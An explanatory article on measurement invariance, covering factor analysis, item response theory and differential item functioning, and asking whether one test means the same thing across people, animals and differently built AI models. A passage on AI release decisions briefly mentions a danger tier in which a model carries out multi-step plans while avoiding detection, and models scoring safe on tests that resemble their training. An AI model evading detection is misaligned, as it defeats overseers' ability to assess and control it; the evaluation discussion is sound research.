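# Measurement Invariance and the Testing of Different Minds, from Animals to AI Systems

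## What does it mean for one test to measure the same ability in different minds?

A test has measurement invariance when respondents who are equal in the ability it measures have the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. Psychologists developed the idea for groups of people, such as speakers of different languages, because a gap between two groups' average scores can come from a real difference in ability or from the test itself. The same uncertainty arises when a test compares a child with a chimpanzee, a person with a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), or two language models that work differently inside.

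Comparisons this wide only make sense if very different systems can share an ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, call this assumption the "cognition thesis". It holds that cognition can emerge in many structurally distinct systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. If so, a person, a crow and a computer might all be able to plan, and perhaps we could measure planning in all three. But Voudouris and colleagues warn that tests designed for people may credit other systems with abilities they lack, or miss abilities they have.

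### Running a test and interpreting its score

Suppose a planning test has 100 puzzles. Each describes boxes in a warehouse, where they must end up and the allowed moves, and the respondent must write a sequence of moves that gets them there. Two AI systems take the test and each solves 70. The first works through the consequences of possible moves until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. The second system's training text included thousands of solved warehouse puzzles, and it answers by recalling a similar one and adjusting a few details. Their scores are equal, but on puzzles unlike anything in that text, the first system should do about as well as before and the second much worse.

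This is a black-box test, in which the examiner supplies inputs and records outputs without looking inside the system. Anything that can take in the puzzle and return a list of moves can take the test, and the examiner needs no theory of how it works. It is therefore easy to show that the test can be run on both systems, but this does not show that 70% means the same thing in both, and in this example the meanings differ. Running the test more carefully would not have exposed the problem, since both systems did solve 70 puzzles.

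Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the gap between a score and its meaning with a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They criticize giving language models human intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, and they describe two ways a score can lose its meaning. The questions may relate to the trait differently in models than in people, or the trait, which researchers defined by observing people, may have no close counterpart in models. The second problem is harder to deal with, because rewriting the questions doesn't help if models have nothing like the trait to measure.

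Psychometrics is the branch of psychology concerned with measurement. Its term for the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure is the *construct*, which here is planning. Nobody can observe planning ability directly, so psychometricians treat it as a *latent variable*, a quantity they infer from test answers. Each warehouse puzzle is an *item*, and whoever or whatever takes the test is a *respondent*.

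What counts as one respondent is less obvious with AI than with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that some researchers treat a model as an individual, others compare the spread of one model's answers with the spread across a human population, and others instruct a single model to play many personas. The choice matters because psychometric methods estimate a test's properties from a sample of respondents, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be.

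*Reliability* is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. If the two systems retake the warehouse test next week and again score about 70%, the test looks reliable. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A test can be reliable without having construct validity. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark, a standard set of coding problems for comparing AI systems. The benchmark's rankings barely change between runs, and it passes every check of internal consistency. But its problems came from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The benchmark reliably measures memorization of particular solutions.

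The chapter takes its definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom: a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. By that standard the warehouse test fails for the second system, whose score depends on what it remembers. The trouble is that one cannot read causes off a table of scores. The chapter makes this precise with a simple model, in which the response $Y_{ij}$ of system $i$ to item $j$ is

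$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\theta_i + \gamma_j\,N_i + z_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is system $i$'s level of the construct, and $N_i$ is its level of something else that also raises scores, in this case recall of similar plans. The numbers $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are how strongly each one affects item $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that system on that item.

Suppose every $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ is 1, and ignore $z_{ij}$. The planner has $\theta = 0.7$ and $N = 0$, and the recaller has $\theta = 0$ and $N = 0.7$, so $\theta + N = 0.7$ for both. The test determines only this sum, so it also can't distinguish them from a system with 0.4 of one and 0.3 of the other. Adding more puzzles of the same kind doesn't help, because recall raises the score on all of them and never averages out. When examiners can observe an unwanted influence, they can address it, for example by shuffling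 multiple-choice options if some models favor the first one. Recall is usually hidden, and then, as the Stanford AIMS Lab notes, a single test cannot separate it from the construct. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as results on puzzles that the system cannot have seen.

Sometimes the difference between the two systems doesn't matter, as long as the boxes end up in the right place. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, separates evaluation of tasks from evaluation of abilities, and allows that some environments are so constrained that success in them requires no general ability. A warehouse that only ever uses the same forty layouts is like that, and its owner could buy either system. The difference starts to matter once somebody uses the 70% to predict what the system will do with a layout nobody has tried, which is how people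 use most test scores.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have a similar, older distinction between *performance* and *competence*. Performance is what a respondent does on a particular test, and competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", and the slip comes from some passing limit on attention or memory. In contrast, a person who speaks only English fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack the knowledge itself.

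The two kinds of failure can look alike, so researchers try to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but this may only show poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone takes this as evidence that they knew about falling all along. The method can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so one project raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, though one animal can't settle it.

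Firestone is mainly interested in machines that perform differently from people despite having a similar competence. The planner in the warehouse might be such a case. Perhaps it can solve 90 of the 100 puzzles but loses 20 of them because its answers exceed a length limit. Its 70% then understates its planning ability while the recaller's 70% overstates it, and the two scores match by accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real version of the problem. A base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer a question in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to possible continuations can still favor the right answer, so whether it passes depends on whether the examiner scores its written answer or those probabilities.

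A subject can therefore pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having it, so a single pass or fail doesn't establish much. The standard example of passing without the ability is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from his owner.

Competence is harder to define than performance, and testers risk using the word for whatever they hoped to find. *Just aware enough* adopts a 2024 definition for AI by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at something when it "tries". The success must also not be a coincidence, which keeps memorization and gaming of the test from counting as competence. This definition is useful because it turns a question about hidden capacities into one about what would happen across many conditions. But it leaves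 open who decides which conditions are appropriate. A length limit that a tester considers part of the task for one system may be an unfair obstacle for another.

### Architectures and model families

An *architecture* is the computational design of an AI system. The three language model architectures that matter most here all handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

- A **transformer**, in its usual form, writes one token at a time, and for each new token it can consult all the earlier text that fits within its input limit.
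- A **state space model** also goes through text in order, but it folds what it has read into a running summary of fixed size and works from that summary, without going back to the earlier tokens.
- A **diffusion language model** starts from a stretch of blanked-out or scrambled tokens and repairs it over several passes, filling in many positions at once.

The labels overlap somewhat. Many diffusion language models use transformer components but differ from other models in how they produce text. Some models mix transformer and state space layers.

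A *model family* is a set of models released under one name, usually with a shared lineage. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are two families, and the best-known models in both are transformers. A family can also include more than one architecture. The Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, for example, include both transformers and a state space model. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists families, architectures and training methods as different ways to group AI systems when looking for test items that unfairly favor some of them.

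Comparisons between model families are weak evidence about how a test would work in a different architecture. If a test works differently in Llama and Qwen models, which are both transformers, the cause may be their training data. If it works the same way in both, it may still work differently in another design, such as a state space model. Most existing studies compare people with language models, or one family of transformers with another, so there is little direct evidence across architectures.

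### Pass marks and release decisions

AI developers use behavioral tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, describes one such process. Before deployment, the company runs a suite of evaluations on a model and compares the results with performance levels it fixed in advance as signs that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The thresholds concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk. The top tier for loss of control includes a model that carries out detailed, multi-step plans while avoiding detection.

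These decisions are being made now. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after additional evaluations, it believed Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. That threshold is in a companion document, the Preparedness Framework. The details may well change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

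Besides test scores, OpenAI considers human experts' attempts to provoke dangerous behavior and outside evaluations, and it describes the final decision as a holistic judgment. Still, someone has to choose the performance levels in advance, and experience with earlier models is the natural guide. The framework's scope follows legal definitions of large, general-purpose models, so a sufficiently large state space or diffusion model would presumably fall under it, as a transformer does. A pass mark suited to one kind of system could then be applied to another without anyone checking that it means the same thing there.

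Suppose a developer finds that transformers scoring below 80% on the warehouse test always fail at long, unsupervised projects, so it sets 80% as the threshold for extra safeguards. A state space model scores 70%. If it lost points because the long puzzle descriptions did not fit in its running summary, it may plan better than any transformer with that score, and the developer will underestimate it. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by treating a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may reveal more later. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Such caution helps with any design, but a safety margin wide enough for transformers may be too narrow for other models, and the developer can't tell from the score alone whether it is.

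For a dangerous ability, then, the worse mistake is a score that is too low. A recaller that scores 70% on the warehouse test looks more capable than it is, which may lead its developer to take unnecessary precautions. In tests of good behavior, a score that is too high is worse. A model that gives safe answers because the test questions resemble ones from its training would score high and might be released because of that score, though its developer still wouldn't know how it would respond to an unfamiliar request.

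## How do psychometricians check that a test works the same way in two groups?

A developer who sets one pass mark for differently built models assumes that equal scores mean equal ability. To check that assumption for groups of people, psychometricians start from a formal version of the definition of measurement invariance. The standard statement comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh. In symbols, a test has measurement invariance if

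$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi).$$

Here $X$ stands for a respondent's answers, $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) for their level of the construct, and $g$ for their group. $F$ is a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, once you know a respondent's level of the construct, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their answers.

Suppose people take the warehouse planning test, some in their first language and some in a second. If second-language readers tend to misread the longer puzzles, they will solve fewer of them than equally good planners who read in their first language, so invariance fails.

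Total scores alone can't show whether a test is biased, since one group may really plan better, and two groups can score equally even when some questions work differently for them. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, has an example of each case. On a 20-question test about homeostasis (how the body keeps its internal conditions stable), 246 men averaged 12.70 and 405 women averaged 11.92. Item-by-item checks found no question that worked differently for men and women with the same knowledge, though with groups this small they could have missed minor differences. The other example is a simulation of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical distributions of total scores. Two of its 20 questions still worked differently for the two groups, and the same checks found both.

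Invariance also depends on how people are grouped. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not among the groups formed by dividing each sex by age.

Psychometricians can't check the equation directly, because $\xi$ is hidden. They therefore add a model of how answers depend on the construct, estimate its parameters in each group, and check whether the estimates match. They mostly use factor analysis for scores on a scale and item response theory (IRT) for answers marked right or wrong.

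### How equal abilities can give unequal scores

Suppose the warehouse test comes in several parts, each scored in points, and treat each part as one item. The factor model of a part is a straight line plus noise:

$$X = \alpha + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon.$$

The *intercept* $\alpha$ is the expected score when the latent variable is zero. The *factor loading* $\lambda$ is how much the expected score rises when the latent variable rises by one unit. The *residual* $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affected this respondent's score on this part, such as a lapse of attention, and averages zero. Each part has its own intercept and loading.

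Loadings can be estimated without observing $\xi$, from how the parts of the test vary together. The covariance of two parts measures how far they rise and fall together. If the residuals are unrelated to one another and to $\xi$, this covariance equals the product of the two parts' loadings times the variance of $\xi$. We can set that variance to 1. Suppose the covariance is 0.48 for parts one and two, 0.40 for parts one and three, and 0.30 for parts two and three. The square of part one's loading is then $0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64$, so the loading is 0.8. The other two loadings are 0.6 and 0.5. Covariances contain no information about intercepts, so Meredith insisted that a check of invariance must also model the groups' average scores.

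A group's average score on a part is $\alpha$ plus $\lambda$ times the group's average on the latent variable. Take two groups that both have a latent mean of 2, and a part with a loading of 1 in both. If the intercept is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, the observed means are

$$0 + 1 \times 2 = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 1 \times 2 = 3.$$

The second group looks better at planning, but the difference isn't real. Perhaps the translator of its version of the test left in a hint that raised everyone's score in that group by a point.

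Unequal loadings distort comparisons of change between groups. Suppose the intercept is 0 in both groups, and the loading is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Both groups take a planning course, and both gain 2 units of planning ability. The observed gain is $1 \times 2 = 2$ points in the first group and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ point in the second, so the course seems to have worked half as well in the second group.

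### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table follows the summary in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), except in the table's last row, where psychometricians disagree.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers may then compare |
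|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which latent variable | No quantities yet |
| Metric | The above, and the factor loadings | Associations, such as covariances and regression slopes |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | Latent means as well |
| Strict | The above, and the residual variances | Individual scores against a cutoff (disputed) |

Configural invariance would fail if all parts of the warehouse test reflected planning among first-language readers, but the parts with long descriptions mainly reflected reading skill among second-language readers. The test would then measure different things in the two groups. When configural invariance holds, the parts group together in the same way for both groups, but a point on the test may still represent a different amount of planning ability in each.

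Metric invariance means that the unit of measurement is the same size in both groups. Researchers can then ask, for example, whether an extra year of schooling goes with the same increase in planning ability in both groups. They need scalar invariance to compare which group plans better, because without it an unequal intercept could still give one group a point that doesn't reflect planning ability, as in the hint example.

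Researchers test the levels with *confirmatory factor analysis*. They specify in advance which items go with which latent variable, and a program finds the loadings, intercepts and variances that best reproduce the averages and covariances in the data. The configural model lets these numbers differ between groups. The metric model forces the loadings to be equal, the scalar model also forces the intercepts to be equal, and the strict model also forces the residual variances to be equal. These models are *nested*, meaning that each is a special case of the one before. A special case can never fit the data better than the more general model, so researchers check how much worse it fits.

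The traditional measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic. If the added equalities are true, chi-square should increase by about the number of equalities added, apart from chance variation. A much larger increase is evidence against the equalities. But chi-square grows with sample size, so in a big study even a trivial difference between groups will cause the equalities to fail the test. Many researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a model that fits well. Leitgöb and colleagues describe the usual rule, which is that a level passes if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

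The two rules can disagree. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students’ perception, motivation, and performance* compared male and female students on a set of measures related to computational thinking. Making the loadings equal added 10 constraints to the configural model and raised its chi-square of 267.65 by only 13.95, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.175$). Making the intercepts equal added 15 more constraints and raised chi-square by 70.15, far more than chance would explain. But the CFI fell only from 0.976 to 0.966, right at the limit, and on this basis the researchers accepted scalar invariance. They rejected equal residual variances on both rules. If they had used chi-square alone, they would have stopped at the metric level and not compared the students' latent means. The choice of rule seems to matter across the field too. *Measurement Invariance Conventions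 and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed published invariance tests and found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance.

Meredith gives an example of failure at the scalar level, using the scores of 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, on 12 cognitive tests. A model with equal loadings fit well when it allowed some tests to have sex differences beyond those in the shared abilities. When Meredith required every sex difference to come from the shared abilities, chi-square rose from 143.27 to 191.05 with only 8 fewer free parameters, and the model no longer fit. One of the tests with its own sex difference measured general information. Meredith thought the cause was almost surely that these men had more education than the women, so using the test as a measure of ability alone would have counted schooling as ability.

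### Is strict invariance necessary?

Leitgöb and colleagues say that whether residual variances are equal across groups doesn't directly affect comparisons of latent means or associations, and that most applied studies don't check. But Meredith held that strict invariance, which includes equal residual variances, is essential for people who use tests in practice, and Wu, Li and Zumbo say it is necessary for comparing a construct across groups.

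Much of this disagreement comes from the different uses they have in mind. Residuals average out in a large group, so they don't bias a comparison of group means, but they don't average out for one person. Suppose equally able applicants from two groups all have an expected score of 70, and an employer accepts anyone who scores above 80. If residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 10 in the second, the employer will accept about 2% of these applicants from the first group and about 16% from the second.

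This also violates the original definition, which covers the whole distribution of answers, not only its average. Under the linear model, a respondent's expected score depends on $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\xi$, and the spread around it depends on the residual variance. If the residuals are normal and unrelated to one another, these quantities determine the whole distribution, so strict invariance satisfies the definition. Applying a pass mark to an AI model is a decision about one respondent, so it is closer to Meredith's case than to a comparison of national averages.

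### Partial invariance

Full invariance is rare in survey data. In 1989 Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed *partial invariance* for cases where only some items fail. Researchers keep the equality constraints on the items that behave alike and let the loadings or intercepts of the others differ between groups. The common rule of thumb is that at least two items must have equal loadings and intercepts before researchers compare latent means.

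The items whose parameters stay equal across groups set the scale for comparing them. Suppose the warehouse test has three parts, all with loadings of 1. Both groups have a latent mean of 2, and every intercept is 0 except that part three has an intercept of 1 in the second group. The observed means are 2, 2 and 2 in the first group and 2, 2 and 3 in the second. A model that forces all the intercepts to be equal attributes some of the extra point to planning ability. If the researchers let part three's intercept differ between the groups, parts one and two place both groups at a latent mean of 2, and the model attributes the extra point to part three's intercept. This corrects only the estimated latent means, so the groups' mean total scores are still 6 and 7.

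Researchers usually find the items to free by looking at the data. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, lists three common methods. The oldest uses *modification indices*, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the model dropped a given constraint. Researchers drop the constraint with the largest index, refit the model and repeat. In the second method, alignment, they start from the configural model and look for the group means and variances that minimize the differences in loadings and intercepts between groups. The third method compares items across groups directly.

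Researchers haven't settled how well partial invariance works. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies in which it was not enough for sound comparisons, and a detailed 2019 simulation by Pokropek and others in which it was enough under a range of conditions. Partial invariance is common; Putnick and Bornstein found it in about a third of the invariance tests they reviewed.

### Item response theory

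A straight line is a poor model for a single warehouse puzzle, which a respondent either solves or doesn't. As ability rises, the line would eventually predict a chance of success above 100%. IRT uses an S-shaped curve instead. In the two-parameter model, the chance that a respondent with ability $\theta$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(a_j\theta + d_j)}{1 + \exp(a_j\theta + d_j)}.$$

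Here $\theta$ plays the same role as $\xi$ in the factor model. The *discrimination* $a_j$ is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and $d_j$ is again an intercept. The item's *difficulty* is $b_j = -d_j/a_j$, the ability at which the chance of success is one half.

A puzzle with $a = 1$ and $d = -1$ has a difficulty of 1. Respondents with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have about a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of solving it. A second puzzle with $a = 2$ and $d = -2$ has the same difficulty, but the chances are about 12%, 50% and 88%, so it better separates weak planners from strong ones.

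The model becomes a straight line again if we use the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. Their logarithm is $a_j\theta + d_j$, so the discrimination $a_j$ corresponds to a factor loading and $d_j$ to an intercept. Checking for invariance again means testing whether both are the same in two groups. Specialists in factor analysis and IRT developed these checks largely separately. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, traces how the two ideas came to coincide by about 2000. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, had already used both methods to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

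### Differential item functioning

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when respondents of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Researchers call one group the *reference group*, usually the majority, and the other the *focal group*, the one they suspect the item disadvantages. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the difference between the two groups' log-odds, at ability $\theta$, as

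$$\Delta_j(\theta) = \delta_j + \gamma_j\theta,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference in intercepts (focal minus reference) and $\gamma_j$ the difference in discriminations. If $\gamma_j$ is zero and $\delta_j$ is not, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every ability, in log-odds. This is *uniform* DIF. If $\gamma_j$ is not zero, the size of the gap depends on ability, and the DIF is *non-uniform*. The gap may even change direction, so that an item is easier for the weaker members of one group and the stronger members of the other.

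The simplest check is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which biostatisticians devised in 1959 and Holland and Thayer later adapted for tests. It sorts respondents by total score, as a stand-in for ability, and compares the two groups only within each score level. Suppose that there are just two levels, a low band and a high band, with 100 respondents from each group in each band. These are the results for one puzzle:

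| Band | Reference group: right | Reference group: wrong | Focal group: right | Focal group: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

In the low band, the odds of success are 40/60 in the reference group and 20/80 in the focal group. The ratio of these odds is about 2.67. In the high band they are 80/20 and 60/40, and the ratio is again about 2.67. The method combines the bands into a common odds ratio. For each band, multiply the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong answers and divide by the number of people in the band. Do the same with the reference group's wrong answers and the focal group's right ones. Then add up the bands:

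$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\dfrac{40 \times 80}{200} + \dfrac{80 \times 40}{200}}{\dfrac{60 \times 20}{200} + \dfrac{20 \times 60}{200}} = \frac{16 + 16}{6 + 6} = \frac{32}{12} \approx 2.67.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, among people with similar total scores, the odds of solving the puzzle are about 2.67 times as high in the reference group.

To see whether chance could explain this, the method compares the reference group's number of right answers with the number expected if group made no difference. In the low band, 60 of the 200 respondents solved the puzzle, so the reference group's expected number is 30, and its actual number is 40. In the high band, the expected number is 70 and the actual number is 80. With the standard formula, the total excess of 20 gives a chi-square of about 18, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

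With thousands of respondents, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, so the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, also grades the size of DIF. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, give the usual conversion, $\Delta_{MH} = -2.35\ln(\alpha_{MH})$. Absolute values below 1 count as negligible, values from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and values of 1.5 or more as large. As odds ratios, the cutoffs are about 1.53 and 1.89. At the upper cutoff, if the reference group has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, equally able members of the focal group have about a 35% chance. The warehouse puzzle scores about −2.3, well into the large category.

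Sorting by score is essential. On a different puzzle, everyone in the low band might have a 40% chance of success and everyone in the high band an 80% chance, whatever their group. If 150 of the reference group's 200 members are in the high band but only 50 of the focal group's 200 are, the reference group would solve the puzzle 70% of the time and the focal group 50%. This 20-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different abilities, and the common odds ratio is 1.

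Mantel-Haenszel needs only simple arithmetic and works with small samples, but it can miss non-uniform DIF. If we swapped the two groups' results in the high band of the table, the reference group would get 60 right and the focal group 80. The calculation would then give $(16 + 6)/(6 + 16) = 1$, which indicates no DIF, even though the groups differ by 20 percentage points in each band. The differences cancel because they point in opposite directions.

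Logistic regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers proposed for this purpose in 1990, can handle both kinds. It models the log-odds of a right answer as

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG,$$

where $S$ is the matching score and $G$ is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is a group difference that is the same at every score, and $\beta_3$ is how much the difference changes as the score rises. Researchers fit the model with and without these terms and compare the fit, much as they do with nested factor models. If $\beta_3$ improves the fit, the DIF is non-uniform. If only $\beta_2$ does, it is uniform.

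With $S = 0$ for the low band and 1 for the high band, the original table gives $\beta_2 \approx -0.98$ and $\beta_3 = 0$. This is uniform DIF, and it matches the earlier result, since $\exp(0.98) \approx 2.67$. With the two groups' results swapped in the high band, $\beta_2$ is still about −0.98 but $\beta_3$ is about 1.96. The focal group is behind in the low band and ahead by the same amount in the high band, which is the pattern Mantel-Haenszel did not detect.

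Both methods use the total score in place of ability. IRT methods estimate ability and the item parameters together, which is more precise but needs more data. *Checking Equity* recommends 500 people per group for a three-parameter model, which adds a term for guessing. With any method, researchers have to allow for the number of items they test. If they check 20 sound items at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm.

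Someone then has to review the flagged items, because the statistics don't show why the groups differed. On a Czech medical school admission test, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. The reviewers thought this was because women there spend more time with children, but they kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Noble and colleagues interviewed fifth graders in Massachusetts about six science questions that experts had picked out as suspect, and tested the questions for DIF. Five of the six showed it. Children from poorer homes and children still learning English more often got these five wrong, even when the interviews had shown that they understood the science and so had what the last section called competence. The researchers concluded that the five questions were unfair.

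### Anchor items and purification

All these methods depend on matching respondents of equal ability, which researchers estimate from the same test. If some items are biased, the total score is biased too, and the matching goes wrong. Researchers therefore put the groups on one scale using *anchor items*, which they assume work the same way in both groups. They then measure every other item's DIF relative to the anchors.

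Psychometricians cannot avoid assuming that some item is free of DIF. Suppose the focal group does worse than the reference group on every item, by the same amount in log-odds. The focal group may have less ability, or every item may be harder for its members than for equally able members of the reference group. Both explanations predict the same answers. Treating one item as free of DIF decides between them, but the conclusion is correct only if that item really is free of DIF.

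Wallin and Huang work through a case with five items, using the Rasch model, a simpler IRT model in which every discrimination is 1. The true DIF of the items, in log-odds, is

$$(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The first three are sound, and the last two are easier for the focal group. Now suppose that a researcher picks the fifth item as the anchor. This sets its DIF to zero by assumption, and everything else shifts down by 0.8:

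$$(-0.8,\ -0.8,\ -0.8,\ -0.2,\ 0).$$

The three unbiased items now look biased against the focal group, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is, which offsets the apparent bias. Both versions predict the same answers, so no measure of fit could reveal the mistake.

When researchers don't know in advance which items work the same way in both groups, they often use *purification*. They start with a provisional set of anchors, often the whole test, and check every item against it. They then remove the flagged items from the set, recompute the scale from the rest, and check every item again, repeating until the set stops changing.

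The same five items can illustrate this. For simplicity, the scale is set so that the anchors' apparent DIF averages zero, and an item is flagged if its apparent DIF exceeds 0.43 in either direction, which is roughly the cutoff for moderate DIF. With all five items as anchors, the true average is 0.28, so the items appear to have DIF of −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32 and 0.52. Only the fifth is flagged. Removing it from the anchors lowers the true average to 0.15, so the fourth item now shows DIF of 0.45 and is removed too. The three remaining anchors have a true average of zero, so each item's apparent DIF now equals its true DIF.

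If the procedure starts from the fifth item alone, it ends with the wrong anchors. The first three items each show −0.8, so they stay out of the anchor set, and the fourth shows only −0.2, so it joins. The two biased items are now the anchors, and their average bias is 0.7. Measured against them, the sound items show −0.7 each and the biased ones only −0.1 and 0.1, so the procedure stops. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that the outcome can depend on the starting set and the order of the steps.

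They and others have developed methods that need no anchors in advance. One method picks, from all the scales that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest total DIF across items, ignoring signs. In the Rasch model, this amounts to treating the item with the median difference in difficulty as free of DIF. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method recovers the right scale here. But it relies on most items being free of DIF. If four of the five items were easier for the focal group by 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the method would flag the one item that worked properly.

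## What does passing or failing an invariance check show?

An invariance check compares items with one another. It can show that four puzzles favor a group more than a fifth puzzle does, but if all five favor the group equally, none stands out and the test passes. A test can also fail even when nothing is wrong with its questions.

### Bias in every item at once

In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a respondent with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b_j$ are $\theta - b_j$. Suppose that clearer instructions make every warehouse puzzle one logit easier for one group (a logit is one unit of log-odds). The log-odds for its members become

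$$\theta - (b_j - 1) = (\theta + 1) - b_j.$$

The right-hand side describes a group whose ability is one logit higher and who took the test with the ordinary instructions. For example, a respondent with an ability of 0 normally has a 27% chance of solving a puzzle with a difficulty of 1. The chance rises to 50% if either the puzzle is one logit easier or the respondent's ability is one logit higher. Because this is true of every puzzle, testing more respondents or adding more puzzles of the same kind won't show which explanation is correct.

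The unit of measurement has the same problem. If every loading were twice as large in one group, ability would appear to vary twice as much in that group.

An unfamiliar answer format or a noisy room could easily affect all the puzzles about equally. Researchers need evidence from outside the test to find out whether this has happened. If they suspect one language version is easier, they could randomly assign fluent bilinguals to the two versions. The two groups should have the same average ability, so a clear gap between their scores would have to come from the test.

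They could also add anchor items that avoid the suspected problem, such as puzzles shown as pictures. If second-language readers match the others on the picture puzzles but are one logit behind on every written puzzle, the text is probably the cause. Using written puzzles as anchors would not help, because they would share the bias. The picture puzzles help only if they work the same way in both groups, which researchers have to justify on other grounds.

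### When an item measures two abilities

An arithmetic test might consist of plain sums and one word problem. Success on the sums depends only on a child's arithmetic ability $A$, but the word problem also depends on reading ability $R$, and the log-odds of solving it are $A + 0.8R$. A child with $A = 1$ and $R = 0$ has a 73% chance of solving the word problem, while a child with the same arithmetic ability but $R = -1$ has a 55% chance. If one group typically reads like the first child and another like the second, the word problem will show DIF when researchers match children on arithmetic ability.

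Yet the same formula applies to every child, and once we know both abilities, also knowing the child's group doesn't help us predict the child's answer. DIF therefore doesn't prove that the two groups solve the problem in different ways.

Whether the word problem is a bad item depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to measure arithmetic alone, reading is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the construct, and the problem is unfair to weak readers. But if the school wants to know who can do the arithmetic in a written recipe or lab instructions, reading is part of the ability, and dropping the problem would make the test worse. If the DIF disappears when researchers match the children on reading as well, reading probably explains it, but the researchers still have to decide whether reading belongs in the construct.

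Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, discuss the same problem in intelligence tests. A subtest that also depends on language will have a lower intercept in a group that knows the language less well. If this lowers everyone's score in the group by the same amount, checking only the loadings will not reveal it. Wicherts and Dolan reanalyzed Dutch data on ethnic minorities' test scores and found that bias which seemed small without a test of the intercepts was severe.

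The word problem would pass the check if the two groups read equally well. It would still measure both reading and arithmetic, so passing doesn't establish construct validity.

### Equal parameters, different processes

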